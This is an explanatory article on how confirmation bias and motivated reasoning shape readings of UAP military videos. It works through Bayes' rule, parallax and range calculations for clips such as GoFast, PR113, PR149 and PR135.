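# Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning in the UFO debate: how weak evidence is read, disputed and weighed

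## The claims, the videos and the two biases

An unidentified flying object (UFO) is something in the sky that neither witnesses nor the people who study the recording can identify. The US government now uses a wider term, unidentified anomalous phenomenon (UAP), which also covers objects in space and under water. Neither term implies anything about what the object is. People disagree about whether ordinary explanations such as birds, balloons, aircraft, drones and camera effects account for every case, or whether any case involves non-human technology or something equally far outside accepted knowledge (the extraordinary hypothesis). Much of the evidence is short, blurred military video, and people who watch the same footage often reach opposite conclusions. This may be partly due to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes, and motivated reasoning, the tendency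 to favour what one would like to conclude.

A clip made public on 9 September 2025 illustrates the disagreement. Eric Burlison, a Republican congressman from Missouri, played it at a House hearing and said that an MQ-9 Reaper, a US military drone, had filmed it off the coast of Yemen on 30 October 2024. According to TWZ (2025), in *Revelation That MQ-9 Reapers Are Now Engaging Aerial Targets*, an object holds a steady path, what Burlison called a Hellfire missile strikes it without detonating, debris flies off, and the object is still travelling when the clip ends after about fifty seconds. George Knapp, an investigative journalist and a witness at the hearing, said that a missile hit a UFO and bounced "right off", and that "it kept going", as ABC News reported in *Congressman shows never-before-seen video at military UFO hearing* (2025).

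Mick West, in *UAP Hearing New Video*, a thread on the sceptical forum Metabunk, interpreted the video as a missile interception filmed from a Reaper drone. Like Knapp, West noticed that the debris kept going. Knapp thought this made the object stranger, but West took it as a sign of a lot of parallax, the apparent motion of an object against its background caused by the observer's own motion. On that reading, much of the apparent speed comes from the movement of the drone carrying the camera, which makes the object more ordinary.

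Other viewers did not divide neatly into believers and sceptics. Later in *UAP Hearing New Video*, a forum member collected their opinions in a table. Chris Lehto, a retired F-16 pilot who analyses UAP footage, thought the object was obviously a balloon and a distraction from better cases. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who also studies UAP, compared it to a Samad drone. Marik von Rennenkampff, a former Defense Department official, thought it was anomalous because three pieces seemed to come out of it one after another. The Pentagon would not authenticate the clip.

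### From the Navy videos to PURSUE

The current phase of the debate began in December 2017, when the public learned that the Pentagon had run a programme to study UFOs, with $22 million in funding over five years. The New York Times published footage from Navy fighter jets the same year, as 6abc reports in *Pentagon declassifies Navy videos that purportedly show UFOs*. The debate has since centred on three Navy videos, known by their filenames, which TWZ gives as FLIR, GO FAST and GIMBAL. FLIR comes from a November 2004 encounter involving the aircraft carrier USS Nimitz. The other two date from January 2015. In GO FAST an object seems to race low over the sea, and in GIMBAL an object seems to rotate in flight. In April 2020 the Department of Defense officially released all three, confirmed that they were Navy videos and said that the phenomena in them "remain characterized as 'unidentified.'"

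On 17 May 2022, Congress held its first public hearing on UFOs in more than fifty years. That July the Pentagon set up the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), replacing a smaller group with a narrower remit. AARO's task, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces the Establishment of the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office* (2022), is to detect and identify objects of interest near military sites and to deal with any threat they pose. Sean Kirkpatrick, a defence intelligence scientist, was its first director, and Jon Kosloski now leads it. Congress held further hearings in 2023, November 2024 and September 2025. Kosloski presented the office's work at the 2024 hearing, and Burlison played the Yemen clip at the 2025 hearing.

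AARO's published findings have disappointed people who hoped for a revelation. Its historical review found no confirmed sightings of extraterrestrial technology, Roll Call (2024) reported. Its latest annual report, published in July 2026, records 319 new reports, and every case the office resolved had a conventional cause, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of government records. That finding covers only the resolved cases. In the same report, AARO complains of a lack of timely and usable sensor data, DefenseScoop (2026) noted, and the office is still investigating a Navy report of roughly 100 objects and watercraft off Virginia. Some critics of AARO are not committed to an alien explanation. TWZ judged the office inconsistent, at best, in releasing imagery, even for cases that AARO says have a harmless explanation.

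The largest release of material came from the White House. On 19 February 2026 President Trump announced that he would direct agencies to identify and publish their files on UFOs and extraterrestrial life. The files are published on a public website, the Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters (PURSUE), run by the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The first batch appeared on 8 May 2026. Anderson (2026), in *Pentagon UAP files part 8*, lists seven more: 22 May, 12 June, 10 July, 7 August, 18 September, 23 October and 20 November. The eighth batch held 40 documents and three videos, some old and some new, and Anderson found no proof of alien craft in any of the eight. Public interest has still been very high. The Department of War (2026) said the site had received more than 1.7 billion hits by the third release.

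The Department of War's *Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters* (2026) describes the archive's materials as unresolved cases, in which the government cannot make "a definitive determination", sometimes for lack of data. The department reports its resolved cases separately. A visitor who browses the PURSUE videos therefore sees the cases investigators could not resolve but not the balloons and birds they identified, and could easily conclude that military cameras constantly record things nobody can explain.

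### Four claims about a video

Arguments about UFO footage tend to slide between four different claims:

1. The video is authentic. A real sensor recorded it at the stated place and time, and nobody has altered it.
2. The object is unidentified.
3. The object moved anomalously, in a way that no known aircraft, animal or drifting object can.
4. The object is non-human technology.

None of these claims follows from the one before it. The 2020 statement confirmed that the three Navy videos were authentic but left the objects in them unidentified. It did not address how the objects moved or who made them. But the Honolulu Star-Advertiser quoted a group's website that presented Navy footage as "credible, authentic confirmation" that UAP are real, and that went on to describe craft with "flight characteristics of advanced technologies unlike anything we currently know". The Navy's authentication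 rules out a hoax but otherwise adds little to the case for those flight characteristics.

"Unidentified" describes what someone knows about an object at a given time, from the data they have. An object can be unidentified because it is extraordinary or because it covers only six pixels. AARO may also be unable to identify an object that a retired pilot, after watching the clip several times, believes he has identified.

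The claim about motion needs measurements to support it. *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos* (Hanks, 2026) describes a review of 112 PURSUE videos by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu, two scientists who advise the US government on UAP. They concluded that an object's apparent speed across the picture does not necessarily indicate its real speed, and that the released files lack the data needed to calculate one from the other. Without those data, a viewer cannot show that the object was fast, and often cannot show that it was slow.

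The claim that an object is non-human technology goes further still, because an object that outperformed every known aircraft might be a secret human one. This claim also differs from the belief that life exists elsewhere, though people often treat doubt about the first as doubt about the second. Dave Hahn, a philosopher who teaches a course on conspiracy theories and scepticism, separates the two in The Skeptic's *The underwhelming reality of the White House's own 'Disclosure Day'*. He readily accepts that there is life beyond the Earth and finds it plausible that some of it is sentient. But he writes that sceptics "erect a firm wall with a door that only hard evidence can unlock" at the claim that such beings have visited.

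Sceptics can conflate the claims too. Showing that a video gives no good evidence of alien technology does not show that the object is a balloon. Identifying it as a balloon is a positive claim that needs its own evidence. In the Yemen case, the object cannot have been both a balloon and a drone, so at least one of those ordinary explanations is wrong.

### Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning

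Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or remembering evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach, whether or not one already believes it. They often produce the same behaviour, and writers on the subject sometimes use the terms interchangeably, but the first comes from expectation and the second from desire.

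Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are easiest to tell apart when a person expects one thing and wants another. A woman who has been sure since childhood that alien craft visit the Earth, and who is terrified of them, might see a blurred light on a video and at once take it for a craft. She would be relieved to learn that it was a balloon, so her interpretation comes from her belief rather than her wishes. This is confirmation bias without motivated reasoning. A man who thinks alien visits very improbable but would love to be wrong might spend an evening looking for flaws in the balloon explanation and never look for flaws in the alien one. This is motivated reasoning, and it goes against what he already believes.

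Sceptics can have the same two biases. An engineer who expects UFOs to be balloons may stop looking as soon as a balloon roughly fits. A columnist who has ridiculed UFO reports for twenty years has a reputation to lose, and may want the balloon explanation to be right even when the evidence for it looks weak.

Confirmation bias and motivated reasoning are hard to separate in practice. Most people like to have been right, so stating a belief in public tends to give them a motive to defend it. An onlooker also cannot safely infer a person's motive from their belief. ABC News reported that at the end of the September 2025 hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna replayed the Yemen clip and asked the witnesses whether it scared them. All of them said yes except Knapp, who was happy that the video was out. Neither reaction establishes how a person reasoned about the footage.

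Nothing above establishes that Knapp or West was biased. Even if either was, that would not settle what the object off Yemen was, because a biased person can be right.

### Weak evidence and Bayes' rule

We can call a reading of evidence distorted only if we have some idea of what an undistorted reading would be. The usual standard comes from probability theory. It starts by comparing how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and a ratio of one tenth means the reverse.

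Weak evidence has a ratio not far from 1, perhaps 2 or 3 in either direction. Ambiguous evidence has a ratio of about 1, meaning that it is about equally probable under two rival hypotheses. Ambiguity in this sense always concerns a particular pair of hypotheses, and it is different from blur. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues point out in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* (2026) that when nobody knows the distance from the camera to the object, a bird near the aircraft can look the same as a larger object farther away. Such a clip may be ambiguous between a bird and a large craft and still be strong evidence that the camera was pointing at something warmer or colder than its background.

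Bayes' rule tells a reasoner what to do with the ratio. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before considering this piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 100 and the likelihood ratio is 10. The posterior odds are then 10 to 100, or 1 to 10. The probability of the hypothesis has risen from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

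Counting cases shows why the rule works. Imagine an archive of 1,010 clips, of which 10 show a drone and 1,000 show something else, so that the odds on a drone are 1 to 100. An object flies a straight course in half of the drone clips, or 5, and in one in twenty of the others, or 50. A straight course is thus ten times as probable for a drone as for anything else. But of the 55 clips that show a straight course, only 5 show drones. The odds that such a clip shows a drone are therefore 5 to 50, or 1 to 10, the same result as the multiplication gave.

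The example also shows the difference between evidence supporting a hypothesis and the hypothesis being probable, which people often confuse. The straight course is fairly good evidence for a drone, but the clip still probably shows something else. A believer who says that a video supports the extraordinary hypothesis and a sceptic who says that the hypothesis remains very improbable may therefore both be correct. In these terms, Hahn's demand for hard evidence is a demand for a likelihood ratio large enough to overcome a low prior. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, but only if it is independent of the first, given each hypothesis. Ten commentators who have all watched the same clip do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

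People with different priors can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. If one starts at even odds and the other at 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 10 takes them to 10 to 1 and 1 to 100. They remain far apart, but both odds have risen by the same factor, and a shared ratio cannot move them in opposite directions.

Confirmation bias can distort the likelihood ratio a person assigns to a video. Suppose a sceptic who puts the odds of a UFO claim at 1 to 100 watches a perfectly ambiguous clip. The ratio is 1, so his odds should not change. But he expects balloons, so the blur looks to him like a balloon, and he treats that impression as new evidence with a ratio of one fifth. He ends at 1 to 500. A believer who starts at 100 to 1 and makes the same mistake in the other direction, with a ratio of five, ends at 500 to 1. Each has counted his prior twice by treating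 its effect on what he saw as evidence from the video. Motivated reasoning can also distort the ratio, if a person chooses whatever value gives the answer he was hoping for.

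## What a single camera can and cannot measure

A camera records an object's direction but not its distance. Viewers of a UAP video have to assume a distance, usually without noticing, and the size and speed they perceive depend on that assumption. AARO's *Effect of Forced Perspective and Parallax View on UAP Observations* (2024) illustrates the problem with the holiday photograph of a tourist who seems to be pushing against the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Viewers aren't fooled because they know roughly how big people and towers are. A featureless sphere in an empty sky gives an observer nothing to compare it with, so someone who underestimates its distance will also underestimate its size.

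### From pixels to speed

*Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos* (Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, 2026) shows how to calculate movement through the air from movement on a screen.

It begins with the number of pixels by which the object's image shifts from one frame to the next. Multiplying that by the frame rate gives pixels per second. Dividing by the camera's angular scale, the number of pixels that cover one radian (about 57 degrees) of the view, gives the angular rate ω. This is how fast the line from the camera to the object swings round, provided the camera itself is not turning:

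ω = pixels per frame × frames per second ÷ pixels per radian

The angular scale depends mainly on the zoom. If an object crosses the whole frame in one second, the line of sight to it turns one degree when the view is one degree wide and 54 degrees when the view is 54 degrees wide, though the two clips can look the same. The scale also varies within a single picture, by 34 per cent between the centre and the corner in a view 54 degrees wide.

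The next step brings in the range, R:

ω × R = sideways speed relative to the aircraft

Multiplying an object's angular speed ω by its range R gives its sideways speed, which is its speed relative to the camera at right angles to the line of sight. An object flying straight at the camera has no sideways speed and does not move across the picture, however fast it is approaching. To get the full relative speed, an analyst divides ωR by the sine of θ, the angle between the line of sight and the direction of relative motion. A sine is never more than 1, so ωR is the lowest relative speed the object can have at that range. To find θ, the analyst needs a record of how the range changed over time.

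These results are still relative to a moving camera. The last step is to add the aircraft's velocity, both speed and direction, to get the object's velocity over the ground.

The object's estimated size also depends on the range. Its width is the width of the image in pixels times the range R, divided by the pixels per radian. If the assumed range doubles, the size and the minimum relative speed both double. The ratio of speed to size stays the same and can be measured from the video. It is the number of its own widths that the object moves sideways each second, as seen from the aircraft. A nearby bird and a distant craft can have the same ratio, so one video often fits both.

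### Parallax

If you hold a thumb at arm's length and look at it with one eye and then the other, it seems to jump against the background. This effect is called parallax. A single camera on a moving aircraft produces the same effect because it views an object from different positions. In AARO's example, an aircraft flies past an object hanging motionless above a river. The crew see the object first against the right bank, then against the water, then against the left bank, so it seems to cross the river in the opposite direction to the aircraft.

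Haqq-Misra and colleagues give a formula for how fast a motionless object seems to cross flat ground or sea when seen from an aircraft. The apparent speed is the aircraft's speed times the object's height, divided by the aircraft's height above the object. Seen from an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second at a height of 4,000 metres, a balloon hanging still at 2,000 metres will seem to cross the sea at 100 metres per second. At 3,000 metres it will seem to move at 300 metres per second, and at 3,600 metres at 900, well over twice the speed of sound.

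Parallax can also hide motion. An object at half the aircraft's height, flying the same way at half its speed, would stay in line with the same patch of sea from the camera's viewpoint and look stationary.

AARO (2024) examined a video from Puerto Rico in which an object seemed to travel at high speed, split in two and go in and out of the water. The office concluded with high confidence that nothing in the video moved anomalously. It attributed the apparent speed to parallax, and the apparent split to two objects that were there all along but were only intermittently visible as the angle of view changed. AARO also accepts that parallax does not explain every report of a fast object.

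### The review of 112 videos

Many military clips do not directly show the object's angular rate, the first number in the calculation, because the camera is following the object. Its turret turns to keep the target near the centre of the frame, so the target barely moves in the image whatever its speed. An analyst who knew where the turret was pointing in each frame could calculate the angular rate, as AARO did for GO FAST by reading the angles off the display. Tracking can also create false manoeuvres, because if the turret stops turning, the object shoots across the frame even though its own motion has not changed.

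Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu sorted the 112 sensor videos in the first five PURSUE releases by what the object does in the frame. It crosses the view in 43, the camera tracks it in 33, and 36 contain some of each. A pixel rate can therefore be measured in at least part of 79 clips. The equation also needs the range, the aircraft's velocity, the angle θ and the angular scale. None of the videos includes any of these, although markings on the picture in one clip allow an estimate of the angular scale.

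A viewer may still recognise an object by its shape, and some measurements can be made without knowing how far away the object is. For example, Haqq-Misra and colleagues used the rate at which brightness flickers to argue that the six objects in another clip, PR135, were birds.

### PR113: a bird or a craft at Mach 6

Only one clip, DOW-UAP-PR113, has a usable angular scale. It is infrared footage from the western United States, dated 1996. A compact dark body crosses the frame in a straight line and is directly visible in four frames, for about a tenth of a second. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu take the row of numbered ticks across the picture to be degrees below the horizontal, which gives 35.4 pixels per degree, or about 2,030 pixels per radian.

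The object moves 142 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second, or 4,260 pixels per second. Dividing by 2,030 gives an ω of about 2.1 radians per second, or 120 degrees per second. The image is about 25 pixels wide, which makes the object's width about 1.2 per cent of its distance. Each possible distance then implies a size and a least speed:

| Distance from the camera | Least speed relative to the aircraft | Width of the object |
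|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 21 m/s (47 mph) | 0.12 m |
| 100 m | 210 m/s | 1.2 m |
| 1 km | 2,100 m/s (about Mach 6) | 12 m |

The same streak of pixels could come from a small bird, as in the first row, or from a craft the size of a small aircraft moving at about six times the speed of sound, as in the last. The paper's abstract gives the speed as Mach 5, but 2,100 metres per second is closer to Mach 6.

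The object could have been stationary. If the aircraft was flying at 100 metres per second and the camera was pointing out to the side, a motionless balloon about 60 centimetres wide and 48 metres away would have crossed the frame at the observed rate. The file does not include the aircraft's actual speed.

The value of ω is also uncertain. If the ticks are not degrees, the scale is wrong. AARO's *DOW-UAP-PR113, Unresolved UAP Report, Western United States, 1996* (2026) adds that someone digitally altered the footage before the Navy's UAP task force received it, but does not describe the alteration. If it changed the playback speed, ω is wrong by the same factor. Most of the almost three-minute file repeats the crossing frame by frame and then replays it more slowly, so a casual viewer's impression of speed may well come more from the editing than from the object. Still, an error of two or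 three times in ω would matter much less than the distance, which changes the answer a hundredfold between the first and last rows of the table.

A believer and a sceptic who disagree about this object may simply be supplying different distances.

### PR149: a ship for scale

In DOW-UAP-PR149, an infrared clip recorded in the Middle East in 2023, a compact object crosses the frame while a large cargo ship travels beneath it. The ship can replace the angular scale, because an analyst who knows its length and how many pixels it covers can calculate how many metres each pixel represents at the ship's distance.

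The ship's hull spans 920 pixels. The object moves 20.2 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second, or 606 pixels per second, which is about two thirds of the ship's length per second. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu judge the ship to be of a class between 150 and 200 metres long. If the object is as far away as the ship, its sideways speed relative to the aircraft would be between 99 and 132 metres per second, or about Mach 0.3 to 0.4. If it is nearer to the camera, its speed is proportionally lower. At a tenth of the distance, the speed would be 10 to 13 metres per second, which a bird could easily reach.

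Mach 0.4 is an upper limit only if three assumptions hold. First, the ship must be no longer than 200 metres. If it lay at an angle to the camera, the true limit is lower, because 920 pixels would then cover less than the full length of the hull. Second, the object must be no farther away than the ship. This is reasonable if the camera was looking down, since anything seen against the sea is nearer than the water behind it. Third, the camera must not have been turning during the crossing, because a turn would add to the pixel rate or subtract from it. AARO's *DOW-UAP-PR149, Unresolved UAP Report, Middle East, 2023* (2026) describes the sensor as panning to follow the object only after the first four seconds, which is consistent with the third assumption but doesn't prove it.

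Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu say the clip rules out supersonic relative speeds, but their limit strictly applies only to the sideways part of the motion. An object coming almost straight at the camera could be moving faster and still cross the frame at this rate.

The clip also limits the object's size. The possibilities listed in the paper include a body 8 centimetres wide moving at 12 metres per second and one 15 centimetres wide moving at 22.5 metres per second. In the same proportion, an object at the ship's distance would be roughly 70 to 90 centimetres wide. So PR149, unlike PR113, is evidence against a large craft crossing the view at several times the speed of sound. It doesn't establish whether the object was a bird, a small drone or something else of that size.

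### What the black boxes remove

Some of the missing numbers may exist but be redacted. According to The Next Web, 108 of the 162 files in the first PURSUE release have redactions, which in the videos are black boxes over parts of the display. Haqq-Misra told The Debrief that the range "might be under the redacted black boxes of some of the videos". AARO says in its *Presidential UAP Transparency Initiative* that the redactions protect military operations, platforms and sensor capabilities, along with witnesses and sensitive sites, and that none conceals a discovery about UAP.

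Whether or not one trusts that assurance, the boxes are little evidence of what the camera filmed. A military that wants to hide how well its sensors work has the same reason to cover the display whether the target is a bird or a spacecraft. The redactions also hinder both sides of the debate by hiding the target's range, which could help show either that it was a bird or that it was moving at extraordinary speed.

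AARO can resolve some cases because its analysts see the classified display data. Outsiders who have only the redacted clip cannot repeat the calculation, so they have to accept or reject AARO's answer largely based on how much they trust the office. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu object that an official conclusion released without its data cannot be tested scientifically, whether it announces alien craft or balloons.

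Some people who believe in non-human craft accept the limits of the footage. Tim Gallaudet, a retired rear admiral, says he knows of classified recordings of objects that are clearly of non-human origin. His first impression of the May release was that some of the videos showed truly anomalous phenomena. But he told DefenseScoop, in *‘Data alone is not disclosure’*, that without metadata, the record of how and where a sensor was operating, it is "impossible to conclude that any of the objects were truly anomalous". The velocity equation supports him on this. In the same article, Jordan Flowers, who directs the Disclosure Foundation, a group that campaigns for the release of UAP records, singled out a video from Greece of an object making several 90-degree turns at about 80 miles per hour. Flowers did not claim that it proved anything, but the speed estimate depends on the object's distance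 from the camera, and someone who has only the video cannot check it.

### The data that would remove the ambiguity

Kopparapu told Hanks that the range to the object, ideally measured over time, is perhaps the most important missing quantity. With one range reading, an analyst could calculate the object's sideways speed from its angular rate and, if the angular scale were also known, its size from the image. A series of readings would show how fast the object was approaching or receding. Flight logs could supply the aircraft's velocity. The camera's field of view would give the angular scale, and its pointing angles would give the angular rate of a tracked object, which cannot be measured from the pixels.

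A second sensor in a different place makes it possible to measure an object's range by parallax. If two cameras are 100 metres apart and both look roughly at right angles to the line between them, their directions to an object 1 kilometre away differ by nearly 6 degrees. At 10 kilometres the difference is about half a degree. This angle and the known distance between the cameras give the range. One camera on a moving aircraft cannot do this reliably for an unknown object, because the object may have moved between the first view and the second. For this reason, the Galileo Project, a Harvard-based group that looks for UAP with its own instruments, is building systems with several sensors at several sites.

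A second sensor would also help establish whether there was an object at all. In its *Unresolved UAP Report* (2025), AARO could not determine whether the signal in another infrared video from the Middle East came from something physical or from the sensor itself, because it had no telemetry and no data from another kind of sensor. NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023) had already listed the lack of multiple measurements, poor calibration and missing metadata as obstacles to the analysis of UAP data.

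An infrared camera does not measure distance by itself, so releasing the redacted data would help establish an object's distance only if someone recorded it. If the crew never took a laser range and no radar tracked the object, the redacted data may not include a distance.

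## Two videos worked through: GoFast and the six objects off Kuwait

The crew of an F/A-18F fighter recorded the Navy's GO FAST video (usually written GoFast) off Florida. Its display shows the range to the object, which the PURSUE sensor videos lack. It also shows the camera's pointing angles and the jet's altitude, speed and bank, so anyone who knows some trigonometry can use the video to work out roughly where the object was.

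### GoFast: where the object was

AARO's *Case: "Go Fast"* (2025) focuses on 13 seconds in which the jet's altitude, speed and bank barely changed. The first three rows of the table are readings from the display, and AARO calculated the rest.

| | Start | 13 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Range to the object | 4.0 nautical miles (7,408 m) | 3.4 nautical miles (6,297 m) |
| Camera elevation | −29° | −35° |
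| Camera azimuth | 49° left of the nose | 57° left of the nose |
| Object's distance below the jet | 3,591 m | 3,612 m |
| Object's distance ahead of the jet's starting point | 4,251 m | 4,510 m |
| Object's distance left of the jet's starting point | 4,890 m | 4,941 m |

We can calculate the object's altitude with a right-angled triangle. The object was 7,408 metres away along a line sloping 29 degrees downwards, so it was 7,408 × sin 29°, or 3,591 metres, below the jet. The jet was at 25,000 feet (7,620 metres), so the object was at 4,029 metres, or about 13,200 feet. The second set of readings gives 4,008 metres. The sea visible behind the object was more than twice as far from the camera as the object was.

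Finding how far the object travelled takes longer, because the jet was both moving and turning. A jet flying at 190 metres per second and banked at 14 degrees follows a circle of radius

speed² ÷ (g × tan 14°) ≈ 14,760 metres

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In 13 seconds the jet flew 2,470 metres round this circle, turned 9.6 degrees to the left, and finished 2,461 metres ahead of its starting point and 207 metres to the left. By then the object was 2,049 metres ahead of the jet and 4,734 metres to its left, measured along the original axes. Adding the jet's own movement gives the 4,510 and 4,941 metres in the table.

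So while the jet covered almost two and a half kilometres, the object moved 259 metres forwards, 51 metres to the left and 21 metres down. By Pythagoras's theorem, the total is

√(259² + 51² + 21²) ≈ 265 metres

That is about 20 metres per second, or 45 mph. When AARO repeated the calculation for every frame, it got 226 metres and 39 mph.

The altitude estimate is much more reliable than the speed estimate. The display rounds the angles to whole degrees and the range to a tenth of a nautical mile. Rounding could shift the altitude by about 100 metres, which hardly matters when the object is 4,000 metres up. But it could also shift the object's horizontal position by about 100 metres at each end of the 13 seconds, and every 100 metres of error in the distance travelled changes the speed by 17 mph. AARO reduced this error by noting the frames in which each reading changed and fitting a curve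 through those points.

The analysis also depends on the displayed range. If that range was wrong and the object was just above the water, the same angles would put it nearly 16 kilometres away at the start, and it would have covered about 2.2 kilometres in 13 seconds, or nearly 390 mph. This is the fast, low object that viewers think they are watching. Members of the sceptical forum Metabunk, in the thread *"GO FAST" Footage from Tom DeLonge's To The Stars Academy*, complained that AARO does not explain how the aircraft's systems measured the range. The complaint is fair, but the range would have to be wrong by a factor of more than two for the object to be just above the sea.

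### Why the speed is uncertain

The figure of 45 mph is a speed through the air, not over the sea, because the display shows the jet's speed as a Mach number, which is measured relative to the air. According to the weather data AARO used, the air at 25,000 feet was moving at 52 metres per second (116 mph) from the west-southwest. To work out the object's speed over the sea, AARO has to add the wind, and for that it needs to know which way the jet was pointing, but the display has no compass heading.

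Relative to the air, the object was moving at about 20 metres per second in roughly the jet's direction. If the wind was behind the jet, the object's speed and the wind's add up to 72 metres per second. If the jet was flying into the wind, the wind was carrying the object the other way at 32 metres per second. AARO calculated the speed for every wind direction in one-degree steps and got a range of about 72 to 161 mph, or 32 to 72 metres per second.

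An object can get some of this speed from the wind. At 13,000 feet the wind was blowing from the west at 30.9 metres per second (69 mph), and a balloon there would drift at that speed. After allowing for the wind, AARO is left with a speed of between 2 and 41 metres per second (5 to 92 mph). The slides Kosloski showed the Senate in November 2024 gave a single speed of about 45 mph, with no allowance for wind.

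The two winds also allow a check that does not require the jet's heading. A balloon drifting at 13,000 feet would move more slowly than the air around the jet. Its speed relative to that air would be about 22 metres per second, allowing for the slightly different directions of the two winds. AARO's measurements of the object's speed through the same air are 17 and 20 metres per second, which fit a balloon well. The direction fits too, but only if the jet was flying roughly into the wind. If the jet had the wind behind it, the object was moving much faster than the wind at its own altitude and must have had some means of propulsion.

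### The replies to AARO

AARO calls the case resolved, but it has not identified the object. It has high confidence only that the object did not move anomalously. An intelligence agency working with AARO estimated from the pixels that the object was a metre across or less, about the size of a bird or a small drone, but AARO judged the video too poor to determine a size.

Some critics think AARO answered the wrong question. Sharp (2024), in *Broken AARO*, quotes Ryan Graves, a former Navy pilot who campaigns for aviators to report UAP, as saying that the pilots "certainly didn't find the object interesting due to its speed". Sean Munger, a former Marine Corps intelligence analyst, told Sharp that AARO had addressed only the name of the file. Graves may well be right about the pilots, but the apparent speed is much of why the public found the clip striking, and AARO's calculation is a good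 answer to anyone who still cites that speed. Munger is also right that a case can hardly be fully resolved while nobody knows what the object was.

Graves offers other reasons to find the object strange. He says the flight crew told him it was one of four flying side by side, about a mile apart, and that a Navy crew filmed the Gimbal video within minutes of this one. The clip shows only one object, so the evidence for a formation is what the crew told Graves nearly ten years later. The timing is also uncertain. The Navy dated both videos to 21 January 2015, but a member of the Metabunk thread quotes a television documentary that put GoFast several weeks after Gimbal. A radar record of four evenly spaced objects would still count against the object being a stray balloon.

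Graves also complained that AARO had not spoken to the weapons systems officer who recorded the video. A sceptic on Metabunk agreed with him on this point, and wanted AARO to find out which way the jet was flying by asking the pilots or checking the mission logs. An approximate heading would considerably narrow the speed range of 5 to 92 mph.

Another argument is that AARO's own figures make the object mysterious, because they show it moving faster than the wind in every case with no visible means of propulsion. One Metabunk member called this the "UFO fan read". The argument fails at the lower end of the range, where the excess of 5 mph is well within the error from rounding alone. Forum members objected that AARO should have drawn error bars and let the range start at zero. AARO acknowledges in its summary that the object may have been moving with the wind, and it warns that its figures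 "should not be used literally".

A speed 92 mph faster than the wind, at the upper end of the range, would rule out a balloon and almost any bird. It would not rule out a drone, although one forum member thought a civilian drone very unlikely so high over the ocean at that time. The object may therefore have been powered, but that does not show it was extraordinary.

The sceptics didn't agree on an identification either. One thought a balloon much more likely than a bird because the range probably came from radar, and another replied that birds are far more common than balloons at sea. A third matched AARO's wind figures to the evening of 24 January, not to the date the Navy gave. If AARO used the wrong day's weather, its wind-corrected speeds are wrong, and so is the comparison with a drifting balloon, but the altitude of 13,000 feet would not change.

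### PR135: six objects at an estimated 480 mph

DOW-UAP-PR135 is almost the reverse of GoFast. Its display gives no range, but the pixels contain good evidence of what the objects were.

The Department of War released the infrared clip on 18 September 2026 with a mission report from an Air Force crew. At 23:22 local time on 29 July 2025, over the Middle East, the crew saw what they described as six small spherical objects "able to change directions quickly and simultaneously". They estimated the objects' speed at 480 mph and their altitude at 22,000 feet (6.7 kilometres), but did not record measuring the range. The last digit of the speed in the report is a letter O, so it could be read as 48 mph, a much more natural speed for a bird, but the official description of the video supports 480.

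Haqq-Misra and colleagues infer from the squadron, the cruising speed and a flight of more than 20 hours that the aircraft was an MQ-9 Reaper. If so, the crew was on the ground watching a screen. Their unredacted display gave them an advantage over the public, but unlike a pilot looking out of a cockpit, they could not describe the objects independently of the video.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues did their study under the UAP Science Advisory Council. Kovac (2026) reported in *The White House goes all in on aliens* that Loeb leads the group, which aims to advise the Trump administration. Loeb and Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society, who have a bet with each other about UAP, are both among the study's authors. They agree that the six objects are best explained as a small flock of birds.

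### The flicker

A flapping wing changes how much of the bird faces the camera, so the bird's image brightens and dims as it flaps. Haqq-Misra and colleagues measured the brightness of each object in every frame for about four and a half seconds. All six flickered steadily, 7.1 to 7.9 times per second, and their brightness varied by 12 to 26 per cent around its running average.

Video compression could have caused this. The file stores its frames in a pattern that repeats every four frames, which at 29.97 frames per second is 7.49 times per second, in the middle of the range. To test this, the researchers added six artificial dots of constant brightness to the video, moved them across the screen at the objects' rates and compressed the result with the original settings. The dots flickered by only 0.6 to 1.7 per cent in that frequency range.

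If the file or the display caused the flicker, all the objects should also flicker at the same rate and in step. The real objects flickered at rates from 7.11 to 7.85 times per second and were out of step with one another, including two that had the same rate. Ten fixed defects in the sensor flickered most strongly at 1.5 to 3.3 times per second. Together, these controls make it very unlikely that the camera or the file produced the flicker.

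The researchers then applied the same method to infrared recordings that Loeb's Galileo Project had made of flying animals near Las Vegas. Five animals flickered 3.4 to 10.0 times per second, with amplitudes similar to those in PR135. Some of them may have been bats, whose wingbeat rates overlap with those of birds.

This comparison shows that flapping animals produce such a flicker, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A stricter test helps narrow these down by requiring a flicker of at least 7 per cent, a threshold based on labelled infrared videos of birds, aircraft and drones. All six objects pass. Haqq-Misra wrote the software for this test too, so the result is not an outside replication, but he has released the software and the videos so that anyone can repeat the measurements.

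Tumbling objects can also flicker regularly. At about 30 frames per second, a flicker of 7.5 per second looks the same on video as one of about 22.5, so the frequency alone does not rule out some kind of slow rotor. Still, birds flying together should flap at similar but not identical rates, out of step with one another, and the six objects flickered in that way. Six tumbling objects could do the same only if they all happened to turn steadily at nearly the same rate.

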